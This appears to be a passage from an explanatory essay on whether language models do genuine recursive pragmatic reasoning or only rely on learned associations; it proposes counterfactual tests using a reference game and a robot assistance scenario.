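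PragReST teaches a model to carry out one step of the recursion in words, by writing out the comparison before answering, so it does not really replace the recursion.

### Recursion or learned regularities?

A correct answer on these tests does not show how the model reached it. "Some students passed" often implies that not all did, so a model could learn the association without considering what else the speaker could have said. Written reasoning is better evidence, and Qwen3's reasoning in the party game often compared alternatives. But the largest models also did well without writing out their reasoning.

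Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that theory of mind requires a person to decide how many levels of belief to consider and then reason at that depth, and that most tests miss the first step. On two difficult tests, GPT-4o identified the required depth almost perfectly from the question, which left mainly a logic problem. In an assistance game, nobody tells the robot whether the user is teaching, so it has to work out the depth itself.

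Success can also depend on the details of a test. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training after the initial stage made models more accurate on stories about false beliefs, such as the one about Sally's marble, but the gains varied with the test conditions. It concluded that only consistently good performance across conditions would indicate real theory of mind.

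A better test would change what the speaker could have said while keeping what she did say the same. In the face game, L<sub>1</sub> takes "glasses" to mean the middle face with probability 0.60. Suppose the listener learns that the speaker does not know the word "hat". Someone who means the face with the hat must now say "glasses", while someone who means the middle face would say "mustache" half the time. The probability of the middle face falls to 0.33, so the face with the hat becomes the best guess. The literal listener gives the middle face a probability of 0.50 in both cases. The test could use invented words and objects so that a model could not rely on familiar associations.

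Passing this test would show that a model takes the speaker's alternatives into account, but not that it computes one agent's view inside another's. A network trained on many such games could learn to map the table directly to the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could look for the literal interpretation in the network's internal activity and alter it. If the model uses that interpretation to reach its answer, the answer should change as the RSA equations predict.

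The same kind of test would work for a robot. Suppose it sees someone keep to the pavement and then learns that she did not know it was watching. She could not have been teaching, so its belief that the grass is allowed should rise from R1's 1/5 to R0's 1/3. A robot that had only learned what walking on the pavement usually means would give the same answer whether or not she knew it was watching.
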